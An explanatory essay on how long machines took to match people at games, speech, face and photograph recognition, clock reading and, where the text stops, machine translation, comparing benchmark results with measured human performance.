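In 2025 a program called Ataraxos beat the best human player at Stratego. It learns by self-play, with a penalty that weakens during training. During a game, a second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program tests possible moves against many of those guesses. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. If the 16 decisive games had been coin tosses, a result at least this good would happen about once in 3,900 tries. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that didn't adapt to him, which makes the result more convincing than a short match would have been.

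### What made some intervals short

| Game | First attempt | Matched people | Years | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player no-limit poker | 1970 or 1998 | 2017 | 47 or 19 | Leading specialists |
| Scrabble | 1977 | 1998 | 21 | A former champion |
| Stratego | By 2007 | 2025 | At least 18 | The most successful active player |
| StarCraft | 2010 | 2019 | 9 | Top 0.2% of ranked players |
| Atari, 57 games | 2013 | 2020 | 7 | A games tester |
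| Dota 2 | 2017 | 2019 | 2 | World champions, restricted game |

The two-year figure for Dota 2 is the most misleading. The game came out in 2013, and OpenAI began work on it after other researchers had spent decades developing self-play and neural networks. The figure leaves out those decades, while the one for poker includes years when nobody had a suitable method or a fast enough computer. Restricting the game to 17 heroes also shortened the Dota 2 figure by an unknown amount.

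Some of the speed was real, because each new game needed less invention than the last. Counterfactual regret minimisation worked first for fixed-bet poker and then, with additions, for no-limit and six-player games. Sokota and colleagues used the techniques behind Ataraxos to set new records for programs at the cooperative card game Hanabi and to beat the best programs at *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game.

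Large amounts of computing also helped. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days over ten months, using as many as 1,536 graphics processors just to update the network. The total was about 770 petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine doing 10^15 operations a second for 770 days. Much of that was used to accommodate changes to the game and the program during development. A new system trained from scratch with the final design took two months and about a fifth of the computing, and won more than 98% of its games against the original.

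Better methods and faster simulators have since made much of that spending unnecessary. Sokota and colleagues estimate that earlier industrial work on Stratego cost millions of dollars, while Ataraxos cost a few thousand to train. Its simulator performs millions of moves a second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a simpler real-time strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

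General-purpose models play without millions of practice games. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges in *Pokémon Red*, a children's adventure game, but often got stuck. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical *Pokémon Blue*, and other models completed games in the series later that year. Gemini took about 800 hours on its first run and 400 on its second, while a person typically needs around 30. It also had help from software that read the game's memory and kept a map, so this did not show that it could play from the screen alone, as the Atari network did in 2013.

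## How long did it take machines to recognise speech, faces and photographs?

The dates when machines matched human experts at recognising speech, matching faces and labelling photographs are based on error rates, because these tasks have no opponent to beat. By the usual counts, speech took 64 years, faces about 50, and photographs either five or about 50.

### From ten digits to telephone calls

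In 1952 engineers at Bell Labs built Audrey, a cabinet of circuits that recognised the spoken digits zero to nine. It tracked the strongest frequencies in the voice and compared them with a stored pattern for each digit. Audrey got at least 97% of digits right, but only after an engineer had adjusted it to one speaker, who had to pause after each digit.

Ordinary speech has no such pauses, and the same word sounds different from one speaker or sentence to the next. From the 1970s researchers dealt with this variation by using hidden Markov models. The program cuts a recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second and treats each word as a chain of hidden states, roughly the beginning, middle and end of each sound. The model estimates how likely each state is to produce a given slice, and how likely it is to continue or give way to the next state. Together, these probabilities show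 how well a word fits the recording. A separate language model estimates how likely the words are to occur together, usually by looking at the previous two or three. The program then chooses the words w with the highest value of

P(w) × P(a | w)

where a is the recording. Suppose a recording fits "fork handles" slightly better than "four candles", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. If the language model gives "four candles" a probability of 0.004 and "fork handles" 0.0001, the products are 0.0012 and 0.00005, and the program writes "four candles".

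Researchers score the result by its word error rate, which compares the program's transcript with a correct one:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "please send the red boxes to our office today" and the program writes "please send red boxes to our new office Monday". The program dropped "the", added "new" and replaced "today" with "Monday", so its error rate is 3/9, or 33%. The measure counts all three mistakes equally, though only the last changes the day the boxes are sent.

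The standard test for conversation was Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. According to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), a Cambridge University system had an error rate of 19.3% in 2000. IBM's winning entry in a 2004 evaluation on other recordings had 15.2%. By 2015 IBM had reached 8.0% on Switchboard.

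Neural networks made most of the later progress possible. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a deep network to score the slices of sound and cut errors in transcribing telephone calls by about a third. Later networks could take in longer stretches of sound. Others replaced the old language models and could predict each word from everything said so far, instead of from the previous two or three words.

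### Microsoft's claim and IBM's reply

In 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recogniser had matched professional transcribers. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, explained that the usual figure for human error, 4%, came from a "personal communication" that nobody could trace. They measured human error again by adding the test recordings to a commercial transcription firm's weekly work without telling the transcribers. One person typed each recording and a second corrected it. The test also included CallHome, a set of more casual calls between friends and relatives.

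In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) repeated the measurement for IBM with more careful transcribers. Three people transcribed the speech independently, and a senior transcriber checked each transcript. An hour of speech took 12 to 14 hours to transcribe and about two more to check.

| | Switchboard error | CallHome error |
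|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so Microsoft's lead of 0.1 points comes to about 21 words. On CallHome, IBM's best transcriber made about 760 fewer errors than IBM's system. Saon and colleagues attributed the difference between the two human scores on CallHome mainly to Microsoft's transcribers leaving out words much more often.

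Both human scores are valid, but they describe different people. Microsoft measured professionals doing routine work. IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment, according to *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021), and IBM used the lowest of their error rates. So it is fair to say that machines matched working transcribers on these recordings in 2016, 64 years after Audrey. Later in 2017 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber.

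Switchboard also made the machines look better than they were. Saon and colleagues found that 36 of its 40 test speakers also appeared in the training data, so a network could have learned their voices. They trained their system on almost 2,000 hours of calls, only 15 of them from CallHome. This helps explain why it did so much worse on CallHome's casual calls, which a careful human transcriber found only slightly harder than Switchboard's.

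Recognisers have since become very accurate on clear speech. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, released in 2025, has an error rate of about 1.6% on clearly read audiobooks but about 10% on recorded meetings, where people interrupt one another. Background noise and distant microphones also cause more errors. Accent and dialect can matter even more. In 2020 a group at Stanford tested five commercial recognisers and found an average error rate of 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Human parity on Switchboard is therefore weak evidence of how well a recogniser will handle a noisy room or an unfamiliar accent.

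### Matching faces

Woodrow Bledsoe, an American mathematician, began work on face recognition in California in the mid-1960s. A person marked points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth on each photograph. The computer calculated 20 distances from those points and searched its records for the most similar set. The method worked poorly when the head turned or tilted, because this changed the distances in the picture.

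Modern face recognition programs learn what to measure. A neural network converts each photo of a face into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for photos of the same person and different for photos of different people. The program reports a match when two lists are similar enough.

In 2014 Facebook's DeepFace, trained on about four million photographs of some 4,000 people, scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test of judging whether two news photographs show the same person. People scored 97.53%, or about 11 more correct pairs in 6,000. But they were untrained online workers, whose answers the researchers averaged, and they saw only tightly cropped faces. When shown the whole photographs, they scored 99.2%. They scored about 94% even with the faces covered, so they could often answer correctly from hair, clothes and background alone.

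*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) set a harder test. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 184 people rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each of 20 pairs of photographs showed the same person or different people. The pairs were chosen to be extremely difficult. The group included 87 professional face examiners and 13 super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability. The rest, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students, had no training with faces.

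The professionals and super-recognisers did better than the untrained groups, though individual scores varied widely. The researchers gave the same pairs to four neural networks developed between 2015 and 2017. All four scored within the human range, and the newest beat the median forensic examiner. Phillips said that three years earlier the best program would have done about as well as an average untrained student. An earlier comparison by NIST had also found examiners far more accurate than computers.

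Counting from 1964, face recognition took about 50 years to match ordinary people and 53 to match a typical examiner. Twenty pairs are too few to rank the best people against the best program. However, averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best network gave more accurate results than averaging two examiners' ratings, which indicates that the network and the examiners make different mistakes.

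Later tests give some idea of how good people can be at recognising faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 97% on a difficult matching test, compared with 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. The gap between the super-recognisers and the examiners could easily be due to chance. In *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, a network that had to tell identical twins apart scored at the top of the range for university students. The study included no examiners or super-recognisers, who would probably have done better than the students.

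### Searching millions of faces

NIST's regular evaluations compare programs with one another, not with people. In one task, a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. A stricter threshold for declaring a match reduces false matches but makes the program miss more true ones. According to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*, the best programs in 2020 missed 0.25% to 0.35% of true matches, with thresholds that allowed one false match per million comparisons for visa photographs and one per 100,000 for police mugshots. Both kinds of photograph have controlled lighting and camera angles, so these rates don't apply to security cameras.

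The other task is to find a person in a large database, where false matches add up. If each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search through 12 million people would produce about 12 false matches. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face-recognition programs, reports that it came first in NIST's latest mugshot searches, the largest of which covered 12 million people, and that it cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that the best programs are still improving.

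A face recognition program's average accuracy can hide differences between groups of people. NIST explains that a system normally uses one fixed similarity threshold for everyone. If the program tends to score faces from one group as more alike than faces from another, that threshold will produce more false matches in the first group and more misses in the second.

No person could search 12 million photographs, so machines are clearly superhuman at this. But a person often has to check the candidates that the program returns, which is difficult even for experts. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that super-recognisers scored 76%, examiners 69% and students 46% on a test that imitates such checks by passport officers.

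### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories, which online workers labelled by hand. From 2010 researchers competed each year on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could give five labels for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which none of the five matched the official label. The winners' results below come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and, for the last two years, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

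| Year | Winner's top-5 error |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2017 | 2.25% |

The big change came in 2012, when a neural network now known as AlexNet won the contest. The next-best team had an error of 26.2%. Earlier entries had measured features that people had designed, such as patterns of edges, and then used a separate program to turn the measurements into a label. AlexNet learned its features directly from the images. Its convolutional layers slide small grids of weights across the picture, so a grid that detects an edge or a patch of fur can detect it anywhere in the picture. Convolutional networks already existed, but the contest supplied enough labelled images to train a large one, and graphics processors made the training fast enough. By 2014 all the leading teams used convolutional networks.

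The human error on the same test, 5.1%, came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of those errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list. The first annotator had trouble with closely related animals, since the list included more than 120 breeds of dog. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error of 6.8% on the same 1,500 images. It was better than the first annotator at telling breeds apart but more often missed small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand.

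Microsoft researchers reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) that their network had surpassed the human result, with an error of 4.94%. They added that this did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general. Even the narrower claim was weak, because the annotator's error was measured on 1,500 images. That gives a 95% range of about 4.0% to 6.2%, so a lead of 0.16 points means little. The 3.57% error that won that year's contest is below this range, so it is better evidence that a machine had passed this one person.

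### Testing people and machines on new photographs

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, thought the contest's scoring, which allowed five guesses, favoured machines. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, for example, so a program that recognises a turtle can name all five and be sure of being right. Allowing only one guess can mark a correct answer wrong, because a photograph of a desk may also show a laptop and a mouse, while the official label names just one of them. They found that 18% of the images they checked in the original set had more than one correct label. They allowed one guess and accepted any correct label.

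Five of the researchers were the human labellers. They trained on 3,000 images, wrote a guide to similar categories and consulted dog experts. Each then labelled 2,000 test images, which took a median of 36 hours. Half of these came from the original ImageNet and half from ImageNet-V2, a newer set that other researchers collected by closely following the original procedure.

| | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images |
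|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Least accurate labeller | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate labeller | 97.3% | 96.5% |

All five people scored within one percentage point of their original accuracy on the new images, while the networks lost five to eight points. Even the least accurate person did better than the best network on the new set. The best labellers got about 99% of inanimate objects right in both sets, while the best network got 95% right in the original set and 89% in the new one. People mostly made mistakes on animals, especially dogs.

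These human scores warrant caution because the labellers were few and highly motivated, and three of them had helped to decide which labels were correct. Those three avoided the images for six months before training. The other two, who had not helped to decide the labels, still scored higher than the best network on both sets.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) raises another objection, arguing that much of the networks' drop occurs because more of the new images have several correct labels. The usual one-label scoring shows a drop of 11 to 14 points. But Shankar and colleagues had already accepted every correct label and still found a drop of five to eight, so images with several correct labels explain only part of it.

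Networks have since caught up on the original images. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a 2022 review, reports that the best networks score 97% or more when any correct label counts, about the same as the most accurate labeller. Nearly half of the remaining "mistakes" turned out to be correct, while 40% were obviously wrong. The newer set, ImageNet-V2, also has bad labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 36 networks averaged 72% on it with one guess and one official label. They averaged 23% on images chosen because other networks had failed them, but 45% on those whose labels proved correct when checked. Many images that networks seem to get wrong are therefore mislabelled, though many others are hard for them.

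### Five years or fifty?

The five-year figure for photographs starts with the first ImageNet contest in 2010, but researchers began trying to make computers recognise objects decades earlier. In 1966, researchers at MIT planned a summer project whose final goal was a program that could name the objects in a picture. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts instead uses LeNet, a convolutional network from 1998, as its earliest example, but notes that it does not know when the first successful systems appeared.

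| Starting point | Years to 2015, when a network passed the 5.1% human error | Years to 2020, when Shankar and colleagues found networks close to their best labeller |
|---|---|---|
| MIT summer project, 1966 | 49 | 54 |
| LeNet, 1998 | 17 | 22 |
| First ImageNet contest, 2010 | 5 | 10 |

Counting from 1966 gives the right figure for how long the skill took, because the MIT project aimed at the skill, whereas counting from 2010 measures how long the contest remained difficult. Two years into the contest period, AlexNet already beat the median error of 19% among five untrained people whom AI Impacts tested.

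Speech, face and photograph recognition reached human level on their best-known tests between 2014 and 2017, even though work on them had begun as much as 14 years apart. The dates are close because all three fields adopted deep neural networks, large labelled collections and graphics processors at about the same time. They also shared designs. A residual network won the 2015 ImageNet contest, and within two years Microsoft and IBM were both using residual networks in their speech recognisers. These networks have shortcuts that carry information past some layers, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Speech took the longest of the three, largely because Bell Labs started so early.

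## Why were models that solve olympiad problems unable to read a clock?

In July 2025, general-purpose models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two months later, the best of 11 such models correctly read only 13% of the clocks in a new test. Olympiad problems are given as text, and a model can work through them in text. To read a clock, a model must measure two angles in a picture, which it doesn't need to do to label the picture "analog clock". Later reasoning can do little to correct a bad measurement. The top score has since risen to about 67%, while people score about 90%. Specialised programs could already read most clocks in ordinary photographs by 2021.

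### Two angles and a way to check them

Anyone reading a clock has to find the dial, tell the hands apart, measure the angle of each hand and combine the two angles into a time. The minute hand goes round once an hour, so it moves 6° a minute. The hour hand takes 12 hours, so it moves 30° an hour, or 0.5° a minute. At h hours and m minutes, the angles clockwise from 12 are

hour hand = 30h + 0.5m

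minute hand = 6m

At 2:35 the hour hand is at 60 + 17.5 = 77.5° and the minute hand is at 210°. Dividing 210 by 6 gives 35 minutes, and dividing 77.5 by 30 gives 2.58, where the whole number is the hour. The remaining 0.58 of an hour is also 35 minutes, so the hour hand shows the minutes too, but only roughly, because misreading its angle by 5° changes the result by ten minutes.

Now suppose the reader swaps the hands. The hand at 210° points exactly at 7, and the hand at 77.5° gives 77.5/6, or about 13 minutes, so the reading is 7:13. The reader could detect the mistake by checking the supposed hour hand, which would be at 216.5° at 7:13 but is at 210°. The difference is only 6.5°, slightly more than the gap between two adjacent minute marks.

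A reader who mistakes the hour hand for the minute hand can't always detect the swap, even with perfect measurements. The minute hand's angle is always 12 times the hour hand's, minus any whole turns. For the swapped reading to be a real time, the hour hand's angle must also be 12 times the minute hand's, and therefore 144 times itself, again minus whole turns. So 143 times the angle must be a whole number of turns, which happens 143 times in 12 hours. The hands overlap at 11 of those moments, when a swap changes nothing. At the other 132, a clock with identical hands could be showing either of two times. Averaged over all times, a swap puts the hour hand 7.5° out of place if the reader chooses the hour that fits best, so a reader who can't tell the hands apart by length or thickness needs to measure their angles accurately.

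### Programs built to read dials

Programs read the dials of electricity, water and gas meters well when they know the dial's shape and style in advance, but clocks vary much more. *It's About Time* (Yang, Xie and Zisserman, 2021) cites clock-reading programs going back to 2016, when Felix Duvallet published one based on a neural network. Developers trained the early networks on computer-drawn clocks and tested them only on more drawn clocks. Other programs looked for edges and straight lines. When Yang and colleagues tried one of these on real photographs, it read 8% to 10% of the clocks correctly.

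Yang and colleagues' clock reader works in three steps. A standard object detector finds the clock and crops the picture. A network then estimates the viewing angle and redraws the dial as if from the front, with 12 at the top. Finally, a second network chooses one of 720 times, one for each minute of 12 hours. In one test, choosing from this list reached 59.6%, but estimating the time as a number never got above 5.4%. The researchers think the numerical version failed because its training penalised near misses too lightly.

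The researchers wrote a program that draws clocks with varied faces, numerals and hands, and made its pictures progressively more like photographs. Nobody labelled any training photographs with the time. The table shows accuracy on the clocks that the detector found in COCO, a standard collection of photographs.

| Change to the reader or its training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain drawn clocks | 12.2% |
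| Blur and colour changes added | 16.3% |
| Varied viewing angles added | 47.8% |
| Shadows and stray lines added | 57.9% |
| Network for straightening the dial added | 59.6% |
| Time-lapse videos added | 73.9% |
| Videos relabelled and training repeated four more times | 82.9% |

The videos helped because time passes at a constant rate. Suppose that frames ten minutes apart give the readings 3:00, 3:10, 4:16, 3:30 and 3:40. Four of them lie on a straight line, so the third should be 3:20. Mistaking the hour hand for the minute hand turns 3:20 into 4:16. The program corrected such errors and added the frames to its training set. It accepted a video only if at least 70% of the readings were within three minutes of the line. By the last round it had labelled about 1.5 million frames from 2,511 videos.

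The finished reader scored 80.4% on COCO photographs, 77.3% on a second collection and 79.0% on stills of clocks in films. These figures include cases where the detector missed the clock, and a reading counted as correct if the hour was right and the minute was within one. The reader still confused the hour and minute hands in ways a person would notice. It read 10:31 as 6:51 on a clock whose hands were similar in length. At 6:51 the hour hand would be almost at 7, but the hand it took for the hour hand was just past 6.

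*It's Time to Get It Right* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower score for the same reader, 18.5% on 5,247 photographs, even though the test allowed an error of two minutes. Both tests draw on the same three sources, and both include 1,244 film stills. At 79%, the reader would get 983 of those stills right, more than the 973 correct readings that 18.5% implies for the entire new test. Choi and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible cause is that they ran the reader without the separate program it relies on to crop each photograph. The low score is weak evidence against the original results until someone explains it.

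### How general-purpose models improved

*Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, February 2025) tested seven general-purpose models on 62 clocks, asking for the exact time. Google's Gemini 2.0 did best, reading 14 clocks correctly (22.6%). OpenAI's GPT-4o got five right, and its reasoning model o1 got three. A reading on a 12-hour dial can be at most six hours off, so random guesses are off by three hours on average. Three of the models had average errors of just over three hours, no better than guessing.

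All seven models misread even simple times on the hour, including 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00. Removing the second hand did not help. o1 was far better at arithmetic with dates than at reading a dial. It answered 80% of questions about calendars correctly, including which date is the 153rd day of the year.

ClockBench, a larger test by Alek Safar, followed in September 2025. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes its 180 clocks with 36 face designs, which Safar made from scratch so that models could not have seen them in training. Five people averaged 89.1%, and the best model scored 13.3%. When people were wrong, their median error was about three minutes, while the best model's was about an hour. People mostly misjudged a hand by a mark or less, and the model often got the hour wrong.

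ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* requires a model to decide first whether the clock shows a possible time, and then to report everything on the dial, which may include the seconds and the date. Further questions ask it to add or subtract time, turn a hand through a given angle or convert to another time zone. There are 720 questions in total, but the published scores each correspond to a whole number of clocks out of 180, so they appear to measure only the reading.

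| Date | Best model | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Best of the first 11 | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| January 2026 | Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | About 50% | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% | 90.7% |

Agarwal (2026) reported the April figure, from Stanford University's AI Index, in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*. The latest figure comes from a report dated 16 September 2026. If 66.7% means 120 clocks out of 180, the 95% range is about 60% to 74%, so chance can't explain the remaining gap. Even so, the top score rose by 53 points in a year.

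Longer reasoning did not always help. On the leaderboard that Qwen topped, its Instruct version scored 39.4%, while its reasoning version, Thinking, scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning set to high. ClockBench hypothesizes that the task requires reasoning about the picture itself, not about a description of it in words. These scores support that hypothesis, but the paired models may also differ in other ways, and a high-reasoning version of GPT-5.4 later took the top score.

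### Too few clocks, and too many at 10:10

Models learn from pictures on the internet, where advertisements usually show watches at ten past ten. A model that has seen thousands of clocks at 10:10 and few at 7:25 can often guess the caption without reading the hands. The habit is strong in image generators too. When Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues asked several generators for clocks at many different times, clocks showing 10:10 made up 26%, 34%, 47% and 48% of the readable results from four of them (*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, 2026).

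Models that read clocks have the same tendency. In ten examples that Choi and colleagues published, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 10:10 four times, though none of the clocks showed that time. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate failures, so four in ten is not an estimate of how often this happens.

Training models on more clocks directly tests this explanation. Choi and colleagues collected 12,483 photographs of clocks, kept only some of those showing 10:10 and labelled the times by hand. They then trained three small general-purpose models further on 7,236 of the photographs. Scores on the test photographs rose from 1.4% to 45.8% for Meta's Llama 3.2, from 2.1% to 34.2% for Google's Gemma 3 and from 6.0% to 20.3% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

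A shortage of examples was therefore a large part of the problem, but the kind of example also mattered. After training on 100,000 drawn clocks, Llama reached only 22.1%, less than half its score after training on far fewer photographs. Having more photographs of one type of clock did not guarantee better results on that type either. Wall clocks were the most common type in the collection, yet the best version of Llama read only 51% of them, compared with 63% of clocks in illustrations. It read 36% of dials without numerals and 28% of wristwatches, which are small and often have reflections on the glass.

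### Which hand is which?

In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on three sets of drawn clocks: one normal, one with distorted dials, and one with thinner hands with arrowheads. They measured the model's average error on 150 clock times, fine-tuned it on 300 further examples from each set, and tested it again.

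| Clocks | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Distorted dial | 23 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 62 minutes | 48 minutes |

GPT-4.1 could read normal clocks fairly well, but changing the hands increased its average error sixteenfold. Fine-tuning helped most where the model was already good. Fu and colleagues conclude that it had learned patterns from its training pictures, such as a thick hour hand, instead of a general method for reading clocks. They assume people would find the altered clocks easy, but did not test anyone.

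Confusing the hands caused most of the error in the third set. Fu and colleagues could tell whether the model had mixed up the hands on 144 of the 150 clocks. It had done so on 45, with an average error of 2 hours 48 minutes, compared with about 15 minutes on the other 99. Those 45 readings accounted for 84% of the error across the 144 clocks.

On photographs, however, swapping the hands explained few of the errors that remained after fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues rescored their models, also accepting the time a reader would get by mistaking each hand for the other. This raised fine-tuned Llama's score only from 45.8% to 48.1%. They say that pure swaps made up 5% to 7% of the remaining errors, but their scores for the three models imply 3% to 4%.

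Part of the difference comes from how the two studies counted mistakes. Fu and colleagues averaged the size of the errors, and swapping the hands usually makes a reading wrong by hours. Choi and colleagues counted each wrong reading once, whatever the size of the error, and their second score accepts a swapped reading only if the model also measured both hands accurately. When they scored hours and minutes separately, accepting swaps raised the hour score by about eight points and the minute score by about seven. Models therefore confused the hands more often than the combined score suggests, but this still explains only a minority of the failures.

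They also tried to teach the models not to confuse the hands, by training each one to prefer the correct answer in pairs of correct and wrong answers. The wrong answer was the model's own mistake if it had made one, and otherwise the time with the hands swapped. This raised Llama's score by less than half a point and Qwen's by 2.7 points. If confusing the hands were the main obstacle in photographs, this training should have helped more.

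### Measuring a short hand

An hour hand often stops well short of the numerals, so a reader has to extend its line to the edge of the dial, which magnifies any small error in direction. Fu and colleagues found that on clocks where GPT-4.1 hadn't confused the hands, its error was largest for the hour hand and smallest for the second hand. They suggest the hands' lengths may explain this. The evidence is indirect, because an answer that is off by one hour counts as a 30° error for the hour hand even if the model judged the hand's direction almost correctly.

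A simpler experiment by Fu and colleagues avoids that problem. They drew dials with only an hour hand and asked GPT-4.1 which of the 60 marks the hand pointed to. The average error was 6.5° with a normal hand and 8.1° with a thin, arrowed one, so the altered shape alone did not make the hand much harder to measure. But on complete clocks, the model's readings were considerably worse with altered hands than with normal ones, even when it had identified the hands correctly. Fu and colleagues suspect that difficulty with one part of the task also disrupts the others.

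A model that misjudges the hour hand's angle by 6.5° will usually still get the hour right. But if it swaps the two hands and reads 2:35 as 7:13, the hour hand is only 6.5° from where it should be at 7:13, and the average gap for all times is 7.5°. A model with an error that large can't reliably use the hour hand to detect a swap, even if its written reasoning includes the correct formula. This may be why skill at mathematics helped so little.

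### A hint from generated clocks

Newer models still seem to have more trouble reading some times than others. The evidence comes from Güzelant and colleagues, who built an image generator that draws clocks at a requested time. They checked its clocks with Yang and colleagues' automatic reader and two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which they chose for their ClockBench results. A clock passed if the reading put both hands within 6° of the requested angles.

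| Reader | Passed at quarter-hours | Passed at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' reader | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |

A clock can fail because the generator drew it wrongly or because the reader misread it, so these figures don't measure reading accuracy alone. The specialised reader's steady figures suggest that the generator drew quarter-hours and other times equally well. If so, the models were much worse at reading the other times. Rounding to the nearest five minutes would produce this pattern, because none of the other times was a multiple of five minutes. A model that rounded would be one or two minutes out, and two minutes is 12° on the minute hand. In Choi and colleagues' examples, all ten answers from the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 were multiples of five minutes, though only four of the clocks showed such a time.

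However, Güzelant and colleagues were testing their generator, and did not give the readers clocks whose true times were known. Three people also read 100 of the generator's quarter-hour clocks, and 75.3% of their readings passed, close to the specialised reader's figure. Nobody did the same for other times, so the two models' apparent weakness needs a direct test.

### The two intervals

Specialised readers took about five years, from Duvallet's program in 2016 to Yang and colleagues' 2021 reader, the first program shown to work on varied photographs. Counting from an earlier clock or gauge reader would make the interval longer. Working on varied photographs is a lower standard than matching people, whom Yang and colleagues did not test on the same pictures. The similar results on generated clocks suggest that their reader is close to human level on large, clear dials, but not that it can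 match people on a scratched wristwatch or an unusual design.

General-purpose models have not yet matched people at reading clocks. A reasonable starting point for measuring the delay is 2024, when Matt Deitke and colleagues published a large set of computer-drawn clocks for training such models. In the September 2026 figures, the best model was still 24 points behind the five people who took ClockBench, so the delay is at least two years.

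## How long did translation, conversation and mathematics take?

Researchers wrote the first programs for translation, mathematical proof and conversation between 1954 and 1966. Machines first matched people at these skills, each by a particular standard, between 2018 and 2025. Each gap of roughly 60 to 70 years is longer than the gap for any of the games. All three skills use text, which suits language models far better than clock faces do.

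### Translation by rules, then by counting

On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. They had picked about 60 sentences in advance, and the program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. It looked up each word, and codes stored with the words determined when to swap two of them and which of two English meanings to use. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown group, forecast that machine translation in important fields might be a reality in three to five years.

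Larger dictionaries and more rules did not enable machines to match human translators, mainly because so many words are ambiguous. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for his toy box. A reader knows that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and no rule of grammar contains that fact. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding largely stopped for more than a decade.

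In the late 1980s, IBM researchers who had worked on speech recognition tried a different approach. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

This is the speech recogniser's formula with a French sentence in place of the recording. The second term measures how well the English accounts for the French. The program learned it from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Nobody had marked which word translated which, so the program had to infer the matches.

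Suppose a translation program has only two pairs of phrases, "la maison / the house" and "la fleur / the flower". At first it treats every French word as equally likely to produce "the", "house" or "flower". It then divides the credit for each English word among the French words in the same pair, in proportion to its current estimates. It uses the total credit for each pairing of a French and an English word to update those estimates.

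| Round | la → the | la → house | maison → house | maison → the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

"La" appears with "the" in both pairs, so the estimated probability that the two words match rises first. This makes "house" more likely to match "maison" than before, and less likely to match "la". With millions of sentences, the same procedure produces a usable dictionary with a probability for each translation.

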